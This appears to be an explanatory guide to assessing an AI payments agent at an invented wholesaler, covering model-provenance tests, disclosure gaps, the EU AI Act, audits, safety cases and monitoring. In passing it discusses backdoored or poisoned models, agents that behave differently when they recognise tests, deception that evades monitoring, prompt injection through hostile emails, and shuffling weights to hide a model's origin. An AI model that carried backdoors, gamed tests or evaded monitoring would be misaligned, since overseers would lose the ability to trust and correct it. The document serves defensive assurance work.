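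A signature is also harder to use when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, as it does here, because the wholesaler never receives the file. The vendor can send the model's fingerprint with each answer for the wholesaler to log. The log would then show when the vendor reported a change of model, but the wholesaler would still have to trust that the fingerprint belonged to the model that produced the answer.

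An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials to models and data. It lists the base model, the fine-tuned versions, the datasets and their licences in a machine-readable format. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software, both have fields for models and datasets. If someone discovers that a public dataset contained poisoned files, a company with such lists for all its agents can find the affected agents in minutes. But the supplier fills in the list, and the company can't tell from a blank field whether the supplier forgot the information or chose not to give it.

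Questioning the model is not a reliable way to check claims about its training data. If the wholesaler wants to know whether the vendor trained the model on a competitor's invoices, a tester can try to make the model repeat one. Succeeding would be strong evidence that the vendor did, but failing would prove little, because even determined users cannot extract every item in a training set (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

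### Test a model's ancestry by querying it

The base model is easier to check. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that works without access to the weights. It relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still resembles its parent. At the wholesaler, the test would go like this:

1. The tester writes T short random prompts whose continuation is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it in the same way.
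2. The tester sends each prompt to the vendor's model g and to the claimed parent f, and compares the first token of each answer. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two agree:

   μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(x) = g(x)]

3. The tester does the same with several control models, which have similar abilities but are not ancestors of g. This shows how often unrelated models agree by coincidence.
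4. A statistical test compares μ with the similarity of each control model, under a stricter threshold to allow for making several comparisons. The tester concludes that g derives from f only if f is significantly more similar to g than every control model is.

Suppose the vendor's model agrees with the claimed parent on 61 per cent of 3,000 prompts. If the closest control model agrees on 38 per cent, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but if it agrees on 59 per cent, the result is inconclusive.

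Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of its positive verdicts were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another. Using more prompts helped the test find more derived models, but also made it pick up resemblances between unrelated ones. A variation that chose the prompts more carefully needed only 500 to reach the same accuracy.

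Those figures come from a harder task, in which the tester has no particular parent in mind. When the researchers named a candidate, as the vendor has done, positive verdicts were almost always correct. But this depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of positive verdicts were correct.

A negative result is weaker evidence, because the test misses 10–20% of derived models, and extensive retraining makes a miss more likely. The researchers assumed nobody was trying to evade the test. The largest models they tested had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the wholesaler's model. The tester also needs direct access to the model, without the agent's instructions and tools, which the vendor may need to arrange.

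### Compare the weights

An auditor who can open the model files has a more powerful method. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random starting points. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. If two companies train models separately, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit in that layer. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps their order.

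The test therefore matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other. The models share an origin if unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2 and so on, and probably do not if the matches are in random order. A rank correlation gives a p-value for each layer, which is the probability of seeing matches at least this orderly if the models were independent. The test then combines the p-values from all the layers.

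Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. The p-values were practically zero for all 69 related pairs, but not for the unrelated pairs. The method could still link a model to the one it was derived from after another 750 billion tokens of training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

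The p-values are exact only if the training treated all units alike and nobody rearranged them afterwards. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the units without changing its answers, so the researchers built a more robust version that compares two sets of signals from the same units. Shuffling affects both sets in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This version can also compare models with different architectures and find individual layers that one model took from another. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as valid p-values should be, and its results on the related pairs were close to zero.

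A model can still inherit behaviour without inheriting weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one. The new model may learn the old one's faults, but the test counts the two as independent because they started from different random weights. This test and the one with prompts can confirm one row of the wholesaler's list, but they can't show what the fine-tuning was for, what earned a reward, or whether the data contained a backdoor.

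### What developers disclose

Most agent developers publish little that would help with the other rows. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presented the first public database of deployed agents and found plenty of information about what the agents could do but not much about safety. The new edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), examined 30 widely used agents in more depth, as they stood at the end of 2025.

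They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Of those 240 entries, 135 were empty because the researchers found nothing public. Products for businesses did worst:

| Kind of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 44% |

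Twenty-five of the 30 developers' entries listed no internal safety test results, and 23 had no information about tests by outsiders. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its model.

HubSpot Breeze, a platform companies use to build agents for sales and support, automatically selects from OpenAI's models, so a customer may be unable to name the exact version behind a given action. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but it doesn't give the method or results. According to Staufer and colleagues, customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the platform.

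The index relies on public information, and only four of the developers sent substantive comments, so some may do more than they publish. It covers agents' features, not the underlying models, so it does not measure how much developers reveal about training. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes training data as particularly opaque and notes that many companies do not even share a model's size or architecture. The wholesaler should expect to get most of its answers by asking before it signs a contract.

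### Duties under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, size, accepted formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

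The wholesaler benefits only indirectly, because the base developer must give this documentation to the vendor that integrates the model, not to the vendor's customers. The base developer must give the authorities the fuller description of training methods if they request it. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence and made the weights public, it may not owe the vendor this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. Even then, it must publish the summary of its training content.

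A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the vendor's two rounds of fine-tuning used 700 million (invented figures). For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning used about 0.005 per cent of the original amount. Even with its reward-based training included, the vendor is almost certainly far below a third.

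The threshold is a practical way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the fine-tuning experiments, very little data compared with pretraining was enough to weaken safeguards. In this case the law does not require anyone to tell the wholesaler about the training most likely to have affected its payments. If the agent were high-risk, the vendor's instructions for use would have to describe its accuracy and known limitations and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the training data. For an ordinary payments agent, the wholesaler has to write its questions into the contract.

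### Trade secrets, security and usefulness

A vendor may have honest reasons to refuse. Its data and reward design may give it an advantage over competitors, and it may have promised other customers not to name them. A published list of known failures would show fraudsters what to try. The vendor could also argue that the information would not help a wholesaler, since nobody can read 400,000 invoices and predict what a model trained on them will do.

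The argument about usefulness is partly right, because even researchers who study fine-tuning have to run experiments to find out what a dataset does to a model. But the wholesaler uses the history only to choose its tests and recognise outdated results. For that, it is enough to know that the vendor rewarded completed invoices or compressed the model after the last evaluation, and neither fact would help a competitor much.

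Secrecy is a better reason for withholding raw data, customer names and the exact design of the training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* distinguishes kinds of data transparency by what the developer has to hand over, and a description of how it cleaned and filtered the data is very different from its contracts with data suppliers. The vendor can therefore give different people different amounts of information:

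| Who sees it | What the vendor shows for release 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The base model and version, the purpose of each training stage, the update policy |
| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | The types of data and who supplied them, what earned a reward, evaluations of the current release, known failures |
| An independent auditor | Training logs, samples of the data, customer names and the weights |

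The auditor would report conclusions to the wholesaler without passing on the material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks with one system. They can query several versions of it and see limited non-public information. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff, and see internal safety documents, samples of the training and testing logs, and parts of the training data. They can also switch off the safeguards to see what each one does.

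On that scale, the shorter audit might not answer the wholesaler's questions, because only the next level includes training logs. A small vendor could hardly afford months of auditing for each release, but the wholesaler's questions are narrower. In a few days, an auditor could check that the training logs contain the stages the vendor described and no others, read the definition of the reward, confirm which release the vendor evaluated, and compare the weights with those of the base model. Several customers could share the cost, since the answers are the same for all of them.

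However, the auditor depends on the vendor's records and cannot attest to a training run that nobody logged. The base model's pretraining is even harder to check, because the vendor did not do it and the developer may have no reason to share its records for an audit of a payments agent. For pretraining, the wholesaler will have to rely on the public summary and on controls outside the model.

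## Decide on approval and say what reopens the assessment

The wholesaler now has results from its tests and timed stop drill, a traced sample of payments, and incomplete answers from its vendor. Someone has to use these to decide whether to approve the agent, approve it with less authority, or refuse it.

### From findings to a decision

In AI-GRACE, Cuneo and colleagues set three conditions for a deployment: evidence that the organisation's controls work; permission under the law, its contracts and its own policies; and an accountable person who accepts the residual risk. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, if the wholesaler's bank requires an employee to release every payment, 6,000 clean test runs do not remove that requirement.

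They also sort each control into one of four states. At the wholesaler (the case is still invented), these could be:

- **Sufficient:** the payment software's limit on unapproved payments, which testers tried to get around with every tool.
- **Partially sufficient:** the log, from which an auditor traced 47 of 50 payments.
- **Absent:** any notice from the vendor before it changes the model.
- **Not yet demonstrated:** the deputy's ability to stop the agent, because the deputy has never led a drill.

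For each gap, the wholesaler asks whether it can close the gap before launch or make it tolerable by giving the agent less authority. If it can do neither, it should reject the agent. Rejection is more likely when the job leaves no time for a person to approve the agent's actions. An agent that has to freeze suspicious card payments within a second would be useless if a clerk had to approve each freeze.

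The finance director owns the agent, and the high tier requires approval by someone who neither built nor bought it. The managing director therefore decides, and accepts the residual risk under his own name. Unlike a payments supervisor, he can also pay for the losses and end the project.

### Reduce the agent's authority

Cuneo and colleagues define five levels of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do | At the wholesaler |
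|---|---|---|
| 0: Assist | Find and summarise information | Show the invoice, order and delivery note side by side |
| 1: Recommend | Recommend an action that a person then decides on and carries out | Advise a clerk to pay or hold |
| 2: Act with approval | Prepare freely, but get approval for every consequential outside action | Prepare payments for a clerk to release |
| 3: Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions within a mandate | Release small payments alone |
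| 4: High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision | Decide which suppliers to pay early in return for discounts |

The level describes what the organisation permits, not how capable the agent is. An agent can have different levels for different actions. In the fictional bank example, the assistant would get level 2 for payments, but the first decision authorizes only engineering and testing because several controls don't exist yet.

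Since the €4,800 payment, the wholesaler's engineers have built rules 2 to 5 into the payment software, moved the bank credential there and removed the agent's permission to edit bank details. These changes produced configuration 15. The managing director could put every payment at level 2, but at six minutes a review, 2,000 invoices would take the clerks 200 hours and cost €8,000 a month. The earlier estimate of 67 hours allowed two minutes per payment, which is too little time to compare three documents.

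He chooses a mixture. After 600 clean test runs, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 0.5 per cent, and at that rate a review costs more than it saves on payments below €1,333. The agent may therefore release payments of up to €1,000 without approval. A clerk approves payments between €1,000 and €5,000, and the supervisor approves anything larger. About 900 invoices a month, averaging €500, fall within the new €1,000 limit. Reviewing the other 1,100 takes 110 hours a month. He lowers the daily limit on unapproved payments from €150,000 to €30,000, because the agent now releases only about €21,000 on a normal working day.

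At the upper bound, ten invoices a month would go wrong. On average, 4.5 of them would be small invoices that nobody reviews, and reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors would miss 2.2 of the other 5.5. The managing director therefore accepts up to about seven wrong payments a month, worth roughly €8,600. Most would go to genuine suppliers, who can return the money or deduct it from the next invoice.

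### Controls for gaps in the model's history

More authority for the agent would need better answers from the vendor. Until they arrive, the wholesaler relies on deployment-layer controls, each of which leaves something uncovered:

| Gap in the history | Control | What the control cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have altered the contractor's 400,000 scans | Payments only into accounts in the supplier records; the €1,000 limit; a monthly sample of 200 payments | A dormant backdoor, or one that slightly overpays a genuine supplier |
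| Whether the recorded sessions taught the model bad habits | Payment software that enforces the order of steps, such as a phone call before payment | Carelessness where no rule applies, such as choosing between two similar orders |
| What earned a reward in training | Extra tests in which the agent should hold the invoice; an alert if it refers fewer invoices to clerks | An agent that behaves differently because it recognises the tests |
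| Whether fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals | No outgoing email and no editing of supplier records | A misleading summary that persuades a clerk to approve |
| How the compressed version performs | The wholesaler's own tests of that version | Kinds of invoice that the tests left out |
| The smaller sources of the base model's data | A rate limit and a daily limit | Small losses that stay below both |
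| When the vendor will change the model | A daily comparison of the model's answers with saved ones | Changes that don't affect those answers |

Sampling is a weak defence against a backdoor. A check of 200 invoices out of 2,000 has a one-in-ten chance of catching any particular bad payment, and if the attacker has not yet used the trigger, there is no bad payment to find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This single exercise suggests that a deployer who sees only outputs should not expect to find a hidden behaviour. The wholesaler should set the agent's permissions and limits as if a backdoor might exist.

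### Link claims to evidence in a safety case

The wholesaler still has to explain why these controls are enough together. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. One part of the wholesaler's case could read:

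- **Claim:** configuration 15 never pays into an account that a clerk has not confirmed.
- **Argument:** the payment software takes the account number from the supplier record, which only clerks can edit. After an edit, it holds payments until a clerk has phoned the supplier.
- **Evidence:** 600 clean runs that followed a change of bank details, and failed attempts by outside testers to get around the check.
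- **Assumptions:** the agent has no other route to the bank, nobody has stolen a clerk's login, and the phone number on file belongs to the supplier.

An assumption can fail while the evidence stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in physical machines, advises against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure. Here a fraudster who had the phone number changed a month earlier could defeat both the supplier record and the phone call, which look like separate safeguards. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) rules out transferring evidence from one deployment to another. On that view, the vendor's good results with other customers can't support the wholesaler's claim.

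Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for the most advanced AI models have departed from practice in safety engineering. Many of these cases cover only the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, base their argument on design decisions made throughout development as well as on testing. The researchers also found a template that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change throughout the system's life.

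The criticism comes from safety-assurance researchers judging a field that has drawn significant interest only since 2024. Habli also helped to write an alternative, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025), in which the case covers the whole system and the depth of the case depends on the risk. Greenblatt of Redwood Research raises a different objection, that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

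A deployer can follow their advice only in part. The wholesaler cannot make an argument about how the base model was designed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that developers of the most advanced models do not currently give customers safety cases for the model as a component. But the wholesaler can design its own part of the system for safety, as it did when it removed the permission to edit bank details. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable safety case templates that link claims to live measurements. These could save a small firm time if it rewrites the argument for its own setting.

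### Grade the evidence

Some claims in a safety case rest on a brochure and others on hundreds of tests. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, propose a way to record the difference. Their model gives one released version of an agent between zero and seven "stripes". It rates 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits, from 0 to 3, and grades the evidence for each rating separately. The wholesaler can use the same scale for its own claims:

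| Grade | Source of the evidence | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | What earned a reward in training |
| E1 | Documentation | The vendor's list of known failures |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The €1,000 limit in the payment software's settings |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | The vendor's accuracy test, if it hands over the records |
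| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | A public collection of prompt injections |
| E5a | The assessor's own sandbox | The wholesaler's 600 runs |
| E5b | Tests independent of developer and assessor | Attacks by a separate testing firm |

Naik and colleagues calculate the score by multiplying each rating, as a share of the maximum, by a credit for its evidence. Documentation normally gets a credit of 0.5 and code 0.7. A strong safeguard that appears only in documentation scores 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, at 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. A buyer who saw only the total could not tell these two cases apart, so Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and the evidence separately. They allow no more than two stripes unless actual runs demonstrate the main safety behaviours.

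They applied the model to 30 public agent projects, with language models as judges and only code and documentation as evidence. Seventeen projects earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 had no definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files. When the judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When they saw a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 did. A low level may therefore reflect which files the judges saw as much as how well the agent was built.

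The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels. They advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment. The wholesaler should use the evidence grades but not the stripes, which would not reflect its suppliers or spending limits anyway.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every finding include the assumptions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them fails. The wholesaler can prepare for this by listing which parts of its assessment each change voids:

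| Change | What it voids | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of the model's behaviour, its history, the monitor's normal values, the estimate of residual risk | Tests of rules in the payment software, the stop drill |
| Prompt | Tests of rules that depend on the model, such as refusing requests to break the rules | The model's history, tests of enforced rules |
| Tool | The inventory, the list of dangerous combinations, tests for ways around each rule | The model's history |
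| Permission | The tier, the authorization trace, the estimate of residual risk | Tests of how accurately the model reads invoices |
| Data source | Tests for hidden commands, accuracy on the new material, the privacy review | The approval process for payments |
| User group | Checks on who may request what, training for reviewers | Tests of invoices that arrive as before |
| Volume | Rate and daily limits, staffing, the expected number of errors | The error rate per invoice, if the mix is the same |
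| Incident | The claim that failed and every claim that shares its assumptions | Claims that rest on separate evidence |

A change in volume is easy to overlook because the agent stays the same. If the wholesaler buys a competitor and receives 4,000 invoices a month, an error rate of 0.5 per cent means 20 wrong invoices instead of 10. Reviews would take the clerks 220 hours a month instead of 110.

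A targeted reassessment is enough for most changes. In the example by Cuneo and colleagues, a bank's assistant starts receiving bills from a new source. The bank must repeat its checks on security, privacy, quality and the supplier, but can keep its evidence about payment approval if that process has not changed. The new source stays outside the operating envelope until the checks are complete.

### The vendor silently replaces the base model

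One Monday night, the vendor switches to a newer base model that costs less to run. It fine-tunes the new model the same way as the old one, keeps the name "release 2.3" and tells nobody.

Every morning, the wholesaler's software sends the model 500 fixed prompts, without the agent's instructions or tools, and compares the first word of each answer with a saved one. Normally about 98 per cent match, but on Tuesday only 64 per cent do. The check adapts the ancestry test by Nikolić and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes statistical "model signatures" that auditors can use to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. A mismatch does not reveal the cause, because new server software or stronger compression can also change the answers.

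The software immediately cuts the agent to level 2, so clerks must approve the small payments, about 43 a day, that it used to release alone. This adds a little over four hours of work a day. The agent ran overnight on an untested model, but the daily limits for Monday and Tuesday cap its unapproved payments at €60,000 in total.

On Wednesday the vendor confirms the change. The 600 test runs, the comparison on hostile emails, the monitor's normal values, the estimate of residual risk and the vendor's documentation of the old base model no longer count. The tests of the payment software, the log and the stop drill remain valid. The clerks' catch rate is doubtful, because a new model may make mistakes that they are not used to looking for.

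Suppose the new model resists hostile emails more often than the old one but misreads more credit notes. The managing director could restore level 3 for ordinary invoices and keep credit notes at level 2. The wholesaler could return to the old model only if the vendor still offered it, which is a good reason for the contract to guarantee continued access.

Without the morning check, the assessment would have looked as valid on Wednesday as it had on Monday.

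### What monitoring can measure

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring after deployment into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is stable, how people interact with it, security, compliance, and its wider effects on society. The wholesaler can already count much of what it needs, such as payments, blocked calls and alerts.

Measuring whether each payment was right is harder. According to the workshop participants and research that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers to compare with a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. An underpaid supplier will probably complain within weeks, but an overpaid one may never mention it. The monthly sample gives the wholesaler some correct answers, but it takes up the clerks' time.

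The participants also lacked good ways to set a baseline, the normal level against which a monitor detects change. If the wholesaler takes its baseline from the agent's first three months and the agent has misread credit notes since the first day, the monitor will treat those mistakes as normal. The baseline should come from the clerks' work before the wholesaler deployed the agent.

Deceptive behaviour is even harder to detect, because evaluation awareness can affect monitoring as well as tests. Logs can also be scattered across several companies' systems, and a deployer often cannot inspect the model's internal workings. A month with no detected incidents is therefore weak evidence. As Cuneo and colleagues point out, an absence of incidents is informative only if the monitoring could have revealed one.

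### Self-assessment and independent assessment

The wholesaler's own staff are best placed to write the inventory and the operating envelope, but they also want the project to succeed. One participant in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an independent audit of a company developing the most advanced models would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of the paper's four audit levels, and $1 million or more at the next. At the lowest level, auditors can find glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but they take most of its statements at face value. At the next level, they can also detect negligence and selective reporting of good results, though they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

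Such prices are not worth paying for a wholesaler that expects to lose at most about €100,000 a year. It can instead pay outsiders for the work its own staff do least reliably. A testing firm can spend a few days attacking the agent, an auditor from another department can trace the 50 payments, and several customers can share the cost of inspecting the vendor's training logs. The outsiders should choose their own cases and must examine the live configuration, because a vendor may otherwise offer a well-behaved test system that lacks one of the live tools.

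Even an independent auditor has a reason to be lenient if they depend on the client for future work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. The assessment report should also state who did each part. Naik and colleagues distinguish between the developer, the adopter and a third party independent of both. The wholesaler is the adopter, so its own tests are second-party evidence.

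### Does a minimum list become paperwork?

Critics of minimum lists fear that people will concentrate on filling them in. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision someone has already made. Barrett and colleagues add that writers under time pressure can now have AI produce a convincing safety document that nobody involved understands. The wholesaler's managing director could sign a flawless summary without knowing what the agent does.

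They propose testing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the document. The person should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. An assessor could ask the managing director:

- **Explain:** Why may the agent pay €900 alone but not €1,100?
- **Reason:** If reviewers caught only half as many errors, what would happen to the limit? By the cost rule it would rise, but a sensible director would improve the reviews first.
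- **Predict:** A supplier's bank details change at noon and its €700 invoice arrives at one. What happens? The payment waits for a phone call.
- **Challenge:** Which assumption in the safety case is the weakest?
- **Revise:** What finding would make you withdraw your approval?

Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to list what he does not understand and say whether it matters. They applied the method to two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. They have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests distinguish understanding from good preparation.

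An assessor can look for other evidence that an assessment is working:

- **It changed something.** The wholesaler's agent lost its permission to edit bank details. A firm that has approved 40 agents without altering any of them has probably been filling in forms.
- **It made predictions that could fail.** The managing director expects no more than seven wrong payments a month. If staff and suppliers find 15, someone has to explain why and correct the estimate.
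- **It reopens when it should.** An engineer can add a harmless sentence to the prompt of a test copy, without warning the assessor, and see how long it takes anyone to notice. If nobody has noticed after a month, the list of triggers exists only on paper.

The objection is still a good reason to keep the list short. For a low-tier agent that sorts newsletters, an honest one-page assessment and a brief test may be enough. If staff had to write a full safety case for such an agent, they would learn to copy old ones.

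### The finished assessment on one page

All entries are invented, including the name:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| **Agent** | Payments agent, configuration 15: vendor release 2.3, prompt version 7 |
| **Decision** | Approved with less authority on 1 October 2026; expires on 1 April 2027 |
| **Authority** | Releases payments of up to €1,000 alone (level 3). A clerk approves those up to €5,000 and the supervisor larger ones (level 2). Never edits supplier records |
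| **Expected behaviour** | Eight rules. Software enforces the limits, the phone call and the checks for duplicates; refusing improper requests and choosing the right order depend on the model |
| **Tests** | 600 ordinary runs and 600 after a change of bank details, all clean (E5a). 90 of 600 hostile emails misled the model, but none led to a payment into an unconfirmed account |
| **Authorization** | Finance director's mandate. An auditor traced 47 of 50 payments; a repeat is due in November, after repairs |
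| **Intervention** | One payment every three minutes and €30,000 a day without approval. The last drill took 31 minutes, enough for about ten payments; the deputy's drill is due in October |
| **Model history** | Base model named. No explanation of the contractor's scans, the recorded sessions or the reward; no notice of updates |
| **Residual risk** | Up to about seven wrong payments a month, worth roughly €8,600. Nobody can rule out a dormant backdoor |
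| **Not understood** | Why release 2.3 follows more hostile emails than its base model. This matters, so the agent may not send email |
| **Reopens after** | A change of model, prompt, tool, permission, data source, user group or volume, or an incident |
| **Risk accepted by** | Tomas Lindqvist, managing director |
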